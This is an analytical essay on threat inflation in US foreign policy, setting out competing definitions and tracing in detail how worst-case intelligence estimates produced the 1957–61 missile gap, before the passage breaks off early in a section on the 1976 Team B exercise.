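# Threat inflation in foreign policy, from the missile gap to Iraq, and claims about theft of frontier AI

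## What threat inflation means and the three cases used to study it

Threat inflation means presenting a foreign danger as greater than the evidence supports, whether or not the speaker believes the claim. Both officials and outside advocates do it. Much of the scholarship dates from the years after 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) collects work from that period, with chapters on hawkish biases in human judgement, militarised patriotism and how rhetoric silenced opponents of the war.

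Most of the cases are American, including the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, the Team B exercise of 1976 and the 2002 estimates of Iraq's weapons. Enough of the records are now public for historians to compare what officials said with the information they had. That comparison is much harder for current claims that foreign rivals are stealing frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time.

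### Three definitions

Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, defines threat inflation as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger. A speaker can do this without lying. In Friedman's example, someone on the beginners' slopes in New Hampshire hears a warning about avalanches, illustrated with stories of helicopter skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Even if every story is true, the listener overestimates the risk because the speaker has left out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

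In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) sets a stricter standard. Threat assessments normally involve some ambiguity, so competent people with the same facts will reach different answers, and cautious ones will lean towards the worse end of the range. Kaufmann calls this ordinary conservatism and accepts it. A claim counts as inflation only when it goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.

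Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, looks at the speaker's state of mind instead. Rosenberg reserves "threat inflation" for people who knowingly exaggerate in order to persuade. Someone who sincerely thinks the danger is massive, and appeals to fear so that others will act, practices "threat emphasis". Rosenberg admits that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the person's intentions, and gives an example from 1947. President Truman wanted money to keep communists from power in Greece and Turkey, and a senator purportedly advised him to "scare the hell out of the American people". Truman's secretary of state, Dean Acheson, later acknowledged that the campaign had sometimes needed language "clearer than truth". The example is hard to classify because Truman and Acheson feared communism but also overstated their case.

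A hypothetical case shows where the definitions differ. A minister warns the public about a neighbouring country's submarines, and independent experts estimate that the fleet has between 10 and 30 boats.

| What the minister does | Friedman | Kaufmann | Rosenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces 60 submarines and believes it | Inflation | Inflation | Emphasis |
| Announces 30 while privately expecting about 12 | Inflation | Within the plausible range, so not inflation on this claim alone | Inflation |
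| Says, correctly, that there could be 30, and omits that experts think this very unlikely | Inflation | Not inflation on this claim alone | Depends on what the minister believes |

Rosenberg's distinction matters a good deal for assigning blame, but it is less useful for deciding whether inflation has happened. Proof of what an official privately believed tends to surface decades later, if at all, while anyone with access to the evidence can compare it with a public statement. This is the reason to use the term broadly, for both sincere and insincere exaggeration. Threat emphasis then means appealing to fear of a danger that the speaker sincerely believes to be as large as stated. A minister who announces 60 submarines in good faith when the evidence supports fewer is both inflating the threat and emphasizing it.

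A fear appeal can do harm even when it is sincere. Rosenberg recounts that after Truman described communism as a global menace, Republicans used his argument against him to demand more aid for the losing side in China's civil war. Truman had warned that such aid would be wasted, but he approved it to protect his plans for Europe.

### Kaufmann's four tests

Kaufmann breaks the definition into four tests, any one of which is enough. The examples here use the same invented minister.

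1. Claims outside the range of expert ambiguity: the experts say 10 to 30 submarines and the minister says 60.
2. Worst-case assertions across unrelated issues: the minister takes the gloomiest available view of the neighbour's submarines, its spies, its president's sanity and its designs on the fishing grounds.
3. Double standards for evidence: the minister accepts one defector's story of a secret shipyard on sight, and demands photographs from another who says the yard has closed.
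4. Circular logic: the neighbour must be hiding submarines because it plans to attack, and it must be planning to attack because it is hiding submarines.

The reasoning behind the test for unrelated issues is roughly statistical. An honest analyst makes mistakes in both directions. If the analyst is as likely to overestimate the threat as to underestimate it on each of five unconnected questions, the chance of overestimating it on all five is one in 32, so a run of alarming errors suggests something other than chance. Dishonesty is one possible explanation, but an agency whose job is to warn will also lean toward alarm on every question. Friedman concedes that prudent warning and inflation are hard to tell apart when the speaker holds such a job.

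The test of expert opinion has a different weakness. It needs experts who are both disinterested and informed, and there may be hardly any on secret military matters. Friedman observes that information about threats comes mostly from governments or from analysts tied to them. Outsiders can spot double standards and circular logic more easily, because these appear in the argument itself. Kaufmann judged that the Bush administration's case against Iraq met all four tests of threat inflation.

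### The marketplace of ideas

The marketplace of ideas is the theory that open debate in a democracy exposes and weeds out false claims, including inflated threats. Voters have reason to examine the arguments for a war because war takes their taxes and lives. A leader who wants a war has to make the case in public, where opposition parties, reporters and independent experts can challenge the evidence. According to the theory, bad arguments lose support, and leaders who expect this don't make them.

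Kaufmann traces the voters' part in this to the economist Anthony Downs and the idea of the median voter, the person in the middle of the political spectrum whose support a majority needs. The political scientist Jack Snyder, whose work on "myths of empire" Kaufmann draws on, makes the more modest claim that democracies correct their errors quickly once experience reveals them. A false alarm that ends within a few years is therefore a failure by the stronger standard but a tolerable result by Snyder's.

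Both versions depend on voters, or people acting for them, being able and willing to check. Friedman doubts that they are. Hardly anyone can afford the surveillance equipment needed to count foreign missiles. A citizen who spent months studying the question would change nothing, so citizens rationally don't bother, while the agencies whose budgets depend on the answer have strong reasons to study it and publicise their views. Friedman thinks the resulting debate is closer to theatre than to a market. He makes an exception for policies that heavily burden particular people. Americans likely to be drafted and killed in Vietnam, for example, became better informed about that war and more opposed to it. Kaufmann objects that the theory works only if no participant starts with a large advantage in credibility, and the White House usually has that advantage in American foreign policy.

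### National Intelligence Estimates

In all three cases the argument depended on a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question such as how many missiles another country will have in five years. It is the agencies' most formal product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 guide for members of Congress. An NIE covers only foreign developments, and its drafters do not directly compare foreign forces with American ones. Other people make those comparisons, often in public. An internal paper of 1968, included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), records that the agencies neither published their missile estimates nor compared the two arsenals. It adds that both defenders and critics of the administration nevertheless used the general thrust of the estimates to support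 such comparisons.

The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 memo by Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz, describes how US intelligence agencies produce these estimates. Senior officials or congressional leaders request an estimate. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, which runs the process, writes down the key questions and divides up the drafting. Analysts from several agencies write the text, agency representatives review it line by line and attach a level of confidence to each key judgement, and the agency heads approve the result. This normally takes several months and can take more than a year, but the Iraq estimate took less than one month. In the 1950s and 1960s, a Board of National Estimates did the drafting under the Director of Central Intelligence. The findings were formally the director's own, so the other intelligence chiefs could argue with him but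 not outvote him.

A chief who disagreed could put a different view on record, traditionally in a footnote. *An Intelligence Role for the Footnote* (Alexander, 2007) explains that among intelligence officers the word has come to mean a member's major disagreement with an otherwise agreed estimate. During the missile gap, the Air Force often dissented with higher numbers and the Army with lower ones, so a politician who wanted a frightening or a reassuring number could find it in the same document. More recently, drafters have sometimes put dissents in the body of the text, as in the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme.

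Having few dissenting footnotes in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is poor evidence of agreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau probably enters more dissents for its size than any other agency, yet a Los Angeles Times article (2005) about the bureau describes analysts who rarely agree on anything and superiors who lose their nerve when it is time to object formally. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, which found that NIEs mostly compile earlier judgements and that their readers have often used them to promote their own agendas.

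Estimates on controversial subjects also attract charges of politicisation, which means distorting intelligence judgements, or how they are presented, to suit a policy. Rosenbach and Peritz note that both parties make this charge, usually when they dislike an estimate's policy implications.

### The three cases

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. US intelligence agencies forecast a rapid build-up of Soviet ICBMs, and John F. Kennedy, running for president in 1960, said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in ICBMs in the early 1960s. In 1961 the agencies discovered that the Soviet force was a small fraction of what they had projected. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, writes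 that the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the alleged gap.

The Team B exercise was an argument inside the government about the intelligence estimates themselves. Pulcini (2022) recounts in *Breaking the ONE* that in 1976 a panel of outside experts, Team B, prepared an analysis of Soviet strategic forces to compete with the NIE that the insiders, Team A, were writing. The panel, whose members Pulcini describes as hardline, concluded that the agencies had misread Soviet intentions and that Moscow was seeking superiority. Several of its projections for Soviet weapons later proved too high, but it is harder to judge whether it was right about Soviet aims.

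In 2002 and 2003 President George W. Bush and his officials told Americans that Saddam Hussein's Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was close to acquiring nuclear ones, was working with al-Qaeda and could not be deterred. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) completed in October 2002 supported much of what they said about weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003, and American inspectors found no stockpiles. Kaufmann thinks that probably none of Iraq's weapons programmes had got beyond planning since 1991.

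### Why the outcome is the wrong test

The most alarming claims about Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons turned out to be false, but that alone does not show that the people who made them inflated the threat. A forecaster who gives war a one-in-five chance has not made an error if peace holds, because at those odds it should hold four times in five. An inflated claim can also turn out to be true. If the minister in the submarine example had made up the number 60, the claim would still be inflated even if 60 submarines were later found.

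Stigler's *The Danger of False Peril* (2016) is a useful list of questions for sceptics, but it relies on hindsight when discussing the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet arsenal grew from 3,322 warheads at the time to roughly 45,000 by 1986, and the United States came through unharmed. Stigler takes this as a strong sign that Kennedy's alarm over the missiles in Cuba was misplaced. But peace can hold even when the odds of war are high, and Kennedy could not have known in 1962 how the next quarter-century would turn out.

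A fair test of threat inflation compares a claim with the evidence its maker had, or could have had, at the time. In the missile gap case, the original estimate and later uses of it need to be judged separately. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, prepared a briefing note in early 1961 that is now among the CIA papers. He was confident about Soviet missile tests but called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal", and wrote that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers. An overestimate presented with those doubts may be an honest mistake, but anyone who repeated the number without them claimed more certainty than the evidence supported.

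The same rule leads to different judgments on different claims about Iraq. Kaufmann argues that the information needed to refute nearly all of them was available before the war. He makes a partial exception for chemical and biological weapons, which are easy to hide and which many experts thought Iraq probably had. Officials were at fault on these weapons for saying they knew Iraq had them.

### Where exaggeration enters

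A claim about a foreign danger passes through three stages. Analysts make an estimate, officials present it, and the public and Congress accept or reject it. The mechanisms that can inflate a threat each operate mainly at a different stage. Finding one of them does not prove that a threat was inflated, because a real danger can reach the public through the same mechanism.

Worst-case framing means presenting what an adversary could do as what it is doing or will do, without giving the probability. It occurs mainly when analysts make the estimate. Military planners have good reason to ask what an enemy could do, and it is not dishonest to estimate only that, but the estimate misleads readers who take it for a forecast. According to the Arms Control Association article, for most of the missile-gap years the agencies were projecting how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, and Americans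 compared that figure with the number their own government planned to build.

Secret evidence, which the person making a claim holds but the audience cannot inspect, affects how a threat is presented. Governments often have to keep evidence secret because publishing it could expose an informant or reveal what a satellite can see. Secrecy also lets the holder choose which parts to release. According to Kaufmann, before Congress voted on Iraq in October 2002, the administration published part of the National Intelligence Estimate to support its case while official dissents stayed classified, so even a diligent reader of the published text could not have known how far the agencies disagreed.

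Whether people accept a claim about a threat depends partly on elite cueing, the process by which they form views on an unfamiliar issue by following leaders they trust. Friedman describes people using proxies of this kind because learning their own interest in a policy takes more effort than it is worth. Elite cueing gives more protection against inflated claims when leaders disagree, because voters then hear that the claim is disputed even if they never look at the evidence. Disagreement also supplies the competing views that a marketplace of ideas needs. In 2002 the Democrats were split over Iraq, and Kaufmann suggests that this also weakened the press, since reporters had few prominent opponents to build critical stories around.

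## How worst-case estimates produced the missile gap

By December 1957 American intelligence had detected four large rockets leaving Tyuratam, a new Soviet test range in Kazakhstan. Two put satellites into orbit. Most agencies thought the other two were ICBM tests, although the Joint Staff's intelligence chief believed they were rehearsals for the satellites. Nobody had found a factory turning out ICBMs in quantity, or a launch site away from the test range. The agencies nevertheless judged, in a special National Intelligence Estimate that month, that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs, with trained crews at finished sites, some time between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

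The figure of 500 missiles came from a feasibility exercise. In *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), since declassified by the CIA, the agencies assumed that Moscow wanted that many and examined whether the Soviet economy could supply them. They estimated the cost of several kinds of fixed site and of a fleet of 50 missile trains with more than 100 carriages each. The programme would cost between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, which they thought the Soviet Union could afford. They wrote that they had selected the figures "arbitrarily" and had no evidence that Moscow was planning this programme.

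The admission about evidence is on page 22 but not in the conclusions, which the agencies also circulated separately. There they wrote that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" ICBM capability as rapidly as possible. In a footnote, they defined "substantial" as 500 missiles and called that definition arbitrary. But anyone who put the two statements together would have mistaken the 500-missile figure, a test case for economists, for a Soviet goal.

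The agencies were more careful the following August. In *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, now in the State Department's published records, they repeated the figure of 500 but warned in a footnote that it was not an estimate of probable Soviet stockpiles.

### The estimates and the missiles

The table compares six estimates with the actual number of Soviet launchers, which CIA analysts worked out later. The actual figures appear in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection edited by Bird and Bird. In the August 1960 row, the agencies' separate figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The first two rows count missiles at finished sites, and the later rows count launchers.

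| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could reach 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | No figure |
| August 1958 | Could reach 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest | No figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 (Air Force: 185) | 350–450 (Air Force: 640) |
| August 1960 | CIA 150, Air Force 200, Army and Navy 50 | CIA 400, Air Force 700, Army and Navy 200 |
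| June 1961 | 50–100 (Air Force: at least 120; Army and Navy: "a few") | 150–300 (Air Force: 550; Army and Navy: 100–200) |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force: about 50) | 75–125 (Air Force: about 250) |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **91** |

The February 1960 estimate of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Even the Army and Navy, whose figures seemed oddly low to their colleagues, overestimated by a factor of 12 in August 1960. The September 1961 projection for two years ahead was about right.

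The three figures for mid-1963 in the August 1960 estimate belong to what the agencies called illustrative programmes A, B and C. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, in the State Department's records, shows that the Director of Central Intelligence chose A, the Air Force B, and the Army and Navy C, while the State Department and two Pentagon offices preferred somewhere between A and B. They all had the same evidence, and they agreed that none of it directly showed the rate of production.

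### Projecting from factories

Air Force analysts had developed their method during an earlier scare about bombers. Fred Kaplan, whose account Bird and Bird reprint, describes how they estimated the output of the Moscow factory that made the Bison, a long-range bomber. They worked out its floor space from captured German aerial photographs. They assumed that the managers used the space as efficiently as possible, ran two shifts, would get faster with practice and would soon have a second factory. From this they estimated that the Soviets would have about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American target planners had separately calculated that a Soviet attack would need about 500, and analysts who believed the Soviets aimed to launch such an attack found the match reassuring.

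CIA economists found the mistake by examining the bombers' tail numbers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. Correcting the batch size halved the projected fleet and invalidated the assumptions about shifts and efficiency.

Kaplan argues that after Sputnik the Air Force simply replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. His claim is hard to check because the 1957 estimate gives no reason for that number. The method used to estimate bombers did carry over to missiles, though. By 1958 the Air Force was measuring the floor space of missile factories, and in the February 1960 estimate the low end of the range assumed that one plant was operating, while the high end assumed two.

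Floor space is a poor guide to a factory's actual output because it sets only the maximum, and the managers may have orders for something else. The Soviet Union was putting great effort into medium-range missiles that could hit Europe. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that it had 250 to 300 launchers for those missiles and 10 to 25 for ICBMs.

### How cautious assumptions multiply

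A chain of estimates like this can produce an extreme answer even when each estimate looks only moderately cautious. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst uses four quantities to estimate how many missiles a country has ready to fire. Each quantity has an 80% chance of being at its likely value and a 20% chance of being at a higher one.

| Quantity | Likely value (80%) | High value (20%) |
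|---|---|---|
| Factories | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles per factory each month | 5 | 10 |
| Months of production | 12 | 18 |
| Share of missiles on launchers | Half | All |
| **Missiles ready to fire** | **30** | **360** |

An analyst who wants to be safe takes the high value each time and reports 360. Each high value has a one-in-five chance of being right, so no single choice is outlandish. But if the four are independent, the chance that all are high is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 625. The average across all the combinations is about 57. A reader who sees only the total can't tell that the analyst added a margin of safety four times.

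The assumption of independence matters a great deal, though. All four quantities might depend on whether the country's leaders have ordered a crash programme. If there is a 20% chance that they have, and such an order would push all four up together, the chance of 360 missiles is also 20%. The Air Force reasoned roughly this way. In its dissents, it argued that Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority, which would imply large numbers at every step. The argument about missiles was therefore partly about Soviet aims, on which nobody had much evidence either.

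### Taking Khrushchev at his word

In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts studied this and similar statements for several months and in June accepted the claim about mass production as fact, according to a CIA history in Bird and Bird.

This was less naive than it now looks, because in 1957 the agencies had correctly noted that Soviet announcements about missile tests usually rested on real performance. But American sensors could detect tests, which gave Khrushchev good reason to be truthful about them. Washington could not see the factories, so his record on tests was little evidence that he would be honest about production. He later boasted that missiles were coming off the line "like sausages". The Arms Control Association article quotes him telling his son, who had asked why he exaggerated,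 that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

### From "could" to "probably will"

The gap Americans spoke of was the difference between what the Soviet Union could build and what the United States planned to build. Kaplan reports that in late 1957 the United States was scheduled to have 24 Atlas missiles, its first ICBM, ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. These plans looked disastrously small because they were set against the 500 missiles the Soviet Union could build. The number the United States could build was much larger than the number it planned. Nobody in Washington knew the Soviet plans, so they could not compare those with the American ones.

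Neil McElroy, Eisenhower's secretary of defence, testified in 1959 that the Soviet Union "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future". In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap. He explained that earlier figures had "dealt with theoretical Soviet capability", while the new estimate dealt with what the Soviet Union would probably do.

That was a better question, but the change was poorly received. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, opened a hearing on 29 January by asking why the government had changed "the yardstick for measuring this threat". Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied several times that the agencies had better evidence as well as a new yardstick, but the senators remained sceptical. Their suspicion is understandable, because the administration was resisting calls to spend more on missiles and appeared to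 have shrunk the threat by redefining it.

The new yardstick did not bring the estimate close to the truth. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964*, the State Department's published text of the February 1960 estimate, gave 140 to 200 as the *probable* number of launchers in mid-1961. The agencies reached this figure partly by calculating how many missiles a Soviet planner would need for purposes such as attacking American nuclear forces, and judging that Moscow was probably aiming for a force large enough to deter the United States or strike it first. The estimate was no longer worded as a worst case, but it still relied on worst-case assumptions. By August the agencies had repeated the calculation and found that small changes in the inputs changed the answer too much for it to be a reliable basis for estimating Soviet goals.

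### Looking for missiles that were not there

Evidence against a large Soviet force had been accumulating since 1958. A panel of outside missile experts that advised Dulles had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, but it had carried out 25. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still thought Moscow could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

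In early 1960 an interagency committee reviewed every suspected ICBM site. The Air Force had its own long list and had briefed other agencies on its conclusions without sharing the data behind them, so the committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to formally request the data from his own service. Of about 95 locations, the committee rated only Tyuratam, the test range, as confirmed. It rated none "probable", four "possible", 12 undetermined, and the rest, nearly 80, doubtful or negative.

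The CIA's missile analysts knew from talking to American contractors that a programme on the scale of the estimates would need a vast workforce, perhaps as many as 500,000 construction workers. They struggled to understand how Moscow could hide that many people.

The Air Force answered that the missiles were somewhere nobody had looked. Much of the Soviet Union was still unphotographed. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, had flown over the country only occasionally since 1956. President Eisenhower, worried about provoking Moscow, had stopped the flights for more than a year. He resumed them in the summer of 1959, largely because of the missile-gap controversy, according to the CIA's official history, *The Final Overflights of the Soviet Union, 1959-1960*. Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that while any territory remained unexamined, Air Force generals could insist that it held large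 numbers of ICBMs.

A partial search that finds nothing can't prove there is nothing to find, but it is still evidence, and its strength depends on how much the searcher expected to find. Suppose the U-2 had photographed a fifth of the places where a launch site could be. If the Soviet Union had two sites, placed at random, there was a 64% chance that the photographs would miss both. If it had 50, the number in the 1957 exercise, the chance of missing them all was about 1 in 70,000. The true odds were less lopsided, because real sites were not placed at random and the U-2 had not reached Plesetsk in northern Russia, one of the most likely locations. Still, finding nothing was much stronger evidence against the Air Force's numbers than against the Navy's.

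In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". According to the CIA's own history of the missile gap, the agency's position was that missiles could have been deployed even without firm evidence of it. That is true, but it is no basis for choosing between an estimate of 50 missiles and one of 200.

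Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, took the opposite position to the Army. Kaplan describes briefings in which they showed photographs of barn silos, medieval monasteries and odd buildings in the countryside and claimed that these were hiding places for ICBMs. By this reasoning, failing to find missiles only showed how well the Russians had hidden them, which is the circular logic in Kaufmann's fourth test.

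Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee worked from very similar raw intelligence to the Americans, and perhaps the same, but produced lower and more accurate estimates of the Soviet ICBM force, mainly because its analysts made different assumptions about Soviet behaviour. Its estimates of medium-range missiles, however, were rather poor for most of the period. The US Army and Navy had a motive for their low estimates, because a small Soviet missile force weakened the Air Force's claim on the defence budget. Still, the low estimates show that competent people could infer far fewer missiles from this evidence.

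### How the high numbers reached the public

The estimates were secret, so the public learned only parts of them, and the alarming parts spread most widely. In November 1957 a committee of outside experts under Rowan Gaither told Eisenhower that the Soviet Union could have a "significant" ICBM force by the end of 1959, enough to threaten American bombers on the ground. The report was top secret, but newspapers soon had some of its conclusions, as Greg Thielmann recounts in *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare*, on RealClearHistory. By 1960 the press was reporting that the Soviet Union had hundreds of working launchers and the United States had none, according to a former official's recollections in the Defense Department's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*.

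Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to run for president in 1960, had a private source in Thomas Lanphier. Lanphier had worked for him at the Air Force and was now an assistant to the president of Convair, the company that made the Atlas missile. In August 1958 Symington took Lanphier to see Dulles. Lanphier said that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Dulles ordered an investigation, which confirmed the CIA's count of six tests.

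Lanphier's objection was reasonable. Convair thought a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, so a country that had carried out only six could hardly be about to deploy 100. He concluded that the test count must be wrong. That month Symington wrote to Eisenhower that his intelligence agencies were misleading him. The count was right, and over the following months Dulles and his staff slowly came to accept that the forecast was wrong.

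Even specialists did not see all the estimates. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving the NIEs after 1958 and relied on Air Force figures. To check that their conclusions did not depend on the Soviets having 500 missiles, they reran their studies with 250, or even 150, but they did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his presidential campaign. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, quotes him as saying, "We are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival". Kennedy preferred the Air Force's figures to the more reassuring ones that Eisenhower's officials gave him, but even the CIA's August 1960 estimate of 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961 was more than double the 65 Atlas missiles on the old American schedule. Kennedy presented the gap as a fact,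 when he could honestly have said that the Soviet Union would probably be ahead for a while and that the agencies' estimates differed by a factor of four.

Eisenhower could not answer with U-2 photographs. The flights violated Soviet airspace, and according to Kaplan nobody in Congress knew the aircraft existed. Soviet radar had tracked it from the start, but openly admitting the flights would have been a public affront and might have ended them. Giving out lower numbers without the evidence had already failed in 1956. The CIA used U-2 photographs to reduce its bomber figures that year without naming the source, and some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the reduction to save money.

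The U-2 photographs undercut the highest estimates, as the search for sites had, but left too much ground uncovered to rule out a sizeable Soviet missile force. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the Cold War historian Derek Leebaert pointed out that U-2s entered Soviet airspace only twice in 1959. He called the popular story that Eisenhower knew from the photographs that there was no gap, and nobly kept quiet, a myth. Eisenhower's confidence seems to have come largely from the bomber gap. In 1958 he had an aide find out what had become of it, and learned that the frightening projections had assumed a second factory that the Soviet Union never built.

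On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk, among other places. The controversy over missiles that US intelligence had not found was one reason for the flight. The shootdown made the U-2 public and ended its flights over the Soviet Union, which made it harder to look for the missiles.

### Preparing for a danger and announcing it

The United States still had reason to take the possibility of a large Soviet force seriously. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an enemy will soon be able to destroy the country's bombers on the ground, a loss of $100 billion. Moving the bombers to more airfields would cost $2 billion and remove the danger. The expected loss without the move is $5 billion, so the move is worth making even though the attack force will probably never exist.

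Suppose the president, to get the $2 billion, tells the public that the enemy *will* have this force. Spending the $2 billion is still sensible, but the president has overstated the probability by a factor of 20. Someone else can then argue for a $60 billion missile programme to prevent the same loss. This looks like a bargain if the public believes the president, but it costs 12 times the expected loss at the real odds. People may reasonably pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, and they may decide that $60 billion is worth it, but they need to know that the chance is 5% when they decide.

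In a footnote in August 1960, the Army's intelligence chief distinguished his belief about Soviet missiles from a planning precaution. He believed that at the start of the year the Soviet Union could have fired only a few ICBMs in an emergency, probably from its test facilities. He added that "for planning purposes" it was prudent to assume a working force already existed.

### How satellites and a spy settled the matter

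In August 1960 the United States recovered film from a reconnaissance satellite for the first time. That one mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. The images were coarse but covered huge areas. A flight in December photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk. Analysts gradually learned that launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges, so they knew what to look for. By the summer of 1961 they could check suspected locations and rule many of them out.

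Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, also told British and American officers in April 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and had hardly any ICBMs. The CIA did not lower its estimates on his word alone, but his report made it easier to believe that the Soviet force was small. It also prompted Roland Inlow, one of the agency's chief missile analysts, to reflect that after three years of urgent intelligence collection, the evidence of missile deployment "really hadn't been much".

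In September the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision", to between 10 and 25 launchers, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), in the State Department's records. They now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they could explain why there were so few. The first Soviet ICBM flew well, but it weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The Air Force still dissented and put the number at about 50.

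Months earlier, in February 1961, Kennedy's own defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had let the story slip in a background briefing for reporters. The next morning's headline said that a Kennedy defence study had found no evidence of a missile gap, and Kennedy was furious. At its *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the JFK Library played a White House recording in which McNamara calls the gap a "myth" created by emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy jokes that he was one of the patriotic and misguided men who spread it.

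### Were the estimates reasonable?

John and Joan Bird, both former CIA analysts, call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". A good deal of evidence supports their view. The agencies had almost no sources inside the Soviet Union. The missile kept flying successfully, and countries usually deploy a weapon once they have perfected it. The CIA consulted some 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, and they did not correct the error. The agencies' estimate of medium-range missiles also held up when the satellite photographs arrived, so it is hard to accuse them of exaggerating everything.

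This defence works well for the 1957 estimate, taken as an estimate of what the Soviet economy could support. It works less well for February 1960, when the agencies claimed to know what was probable. By then they had seen too few tests and no launch sites away from the test range. Even if the analysts sincerely believed their estimate of 140 to 200 for mid-1961, it was higher and more precise than the evidence justified. Six months later, their figures for the same date ran from 50 to 200.

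The estimates stayed too high partly because the estimators had started from an arbitrary figure of 500 missiles. The CIA's history records that after 1957 they intended to make "relatively gradual adjustments", so each reduction began from the previous figure. An analyst new to the problem in early 1960, who knew of about 25 tests and no confirmed site outside the test range, would have had little reason to suggest a number in the hundreds. Caution about changing an estimate can also make it too low, and later in the 1960s the agencies tended to expect fewer missiles than the Soviet Union built.

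## How Team B judged Soviet intentions in 1976

By the mid-1970s American analysts could count Soviet missile silos in satellite photographs, and the argument in Washington shifted to what Soviet leaders wanted the missiles for. Worst-case assumptions about intentions are harder to correct than those about numbers. Factory capacity limits how many missiles an analyst can plausibly assume, and photographs eventually show whether the estimate was right. A guess about intentions has no comparable limit, and it affects how the analyst interprets all the other evidence. For example, Soviet air-raid shelters look like preparation for starting a nuclear war if the analyst thinks Soviet leaders want to fight and win one, but like a precaution if the analyst thinks they fear an American attack.

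### Why a second opinion

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the White House, thought the National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet nuclear forces were too complacent. The agencies had indeed predicted too few missiles for much of the 1960s. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described what followed in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). In August 1975 the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied that the board should first examine the estimate then in preparation. The board found that estimate weak and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had since replaced Colby, agreed.

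Many historians attribute the exercise to the politics of 1976, when Ford faced a challenge from Republicans who opposed arms control with Moscow. Pulcini accepts that this pressure made Ford give in, but finds that the dispute began about ten years earlier. In 1966 Henry Owen, the State Department's head of policy planning, suggested that a group of inside and outside experts reconsider Soviet intentions before the United States decided on a missile defence. A White House staff member dismissed the idea as "another Gaither panel", a reference to the 1957 committee that had helped start the missile-gap scare. In 1969 the estimators refused the Nixon administration's request to say that a new Soviet missile carried several independently aimed warheads, which would have helped justify a missile defence. Officials also complained that the estimates described Soviet weapons without explaining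 them. Colby abolished the office that drafted the estimates in 1973, but critics of the estimates were still not satisfied.

The board's complaint therefore had a longer and more respectable history than the election-year story suggests. Pulcini still calls Team B's report biased.

### Choosing the assessors

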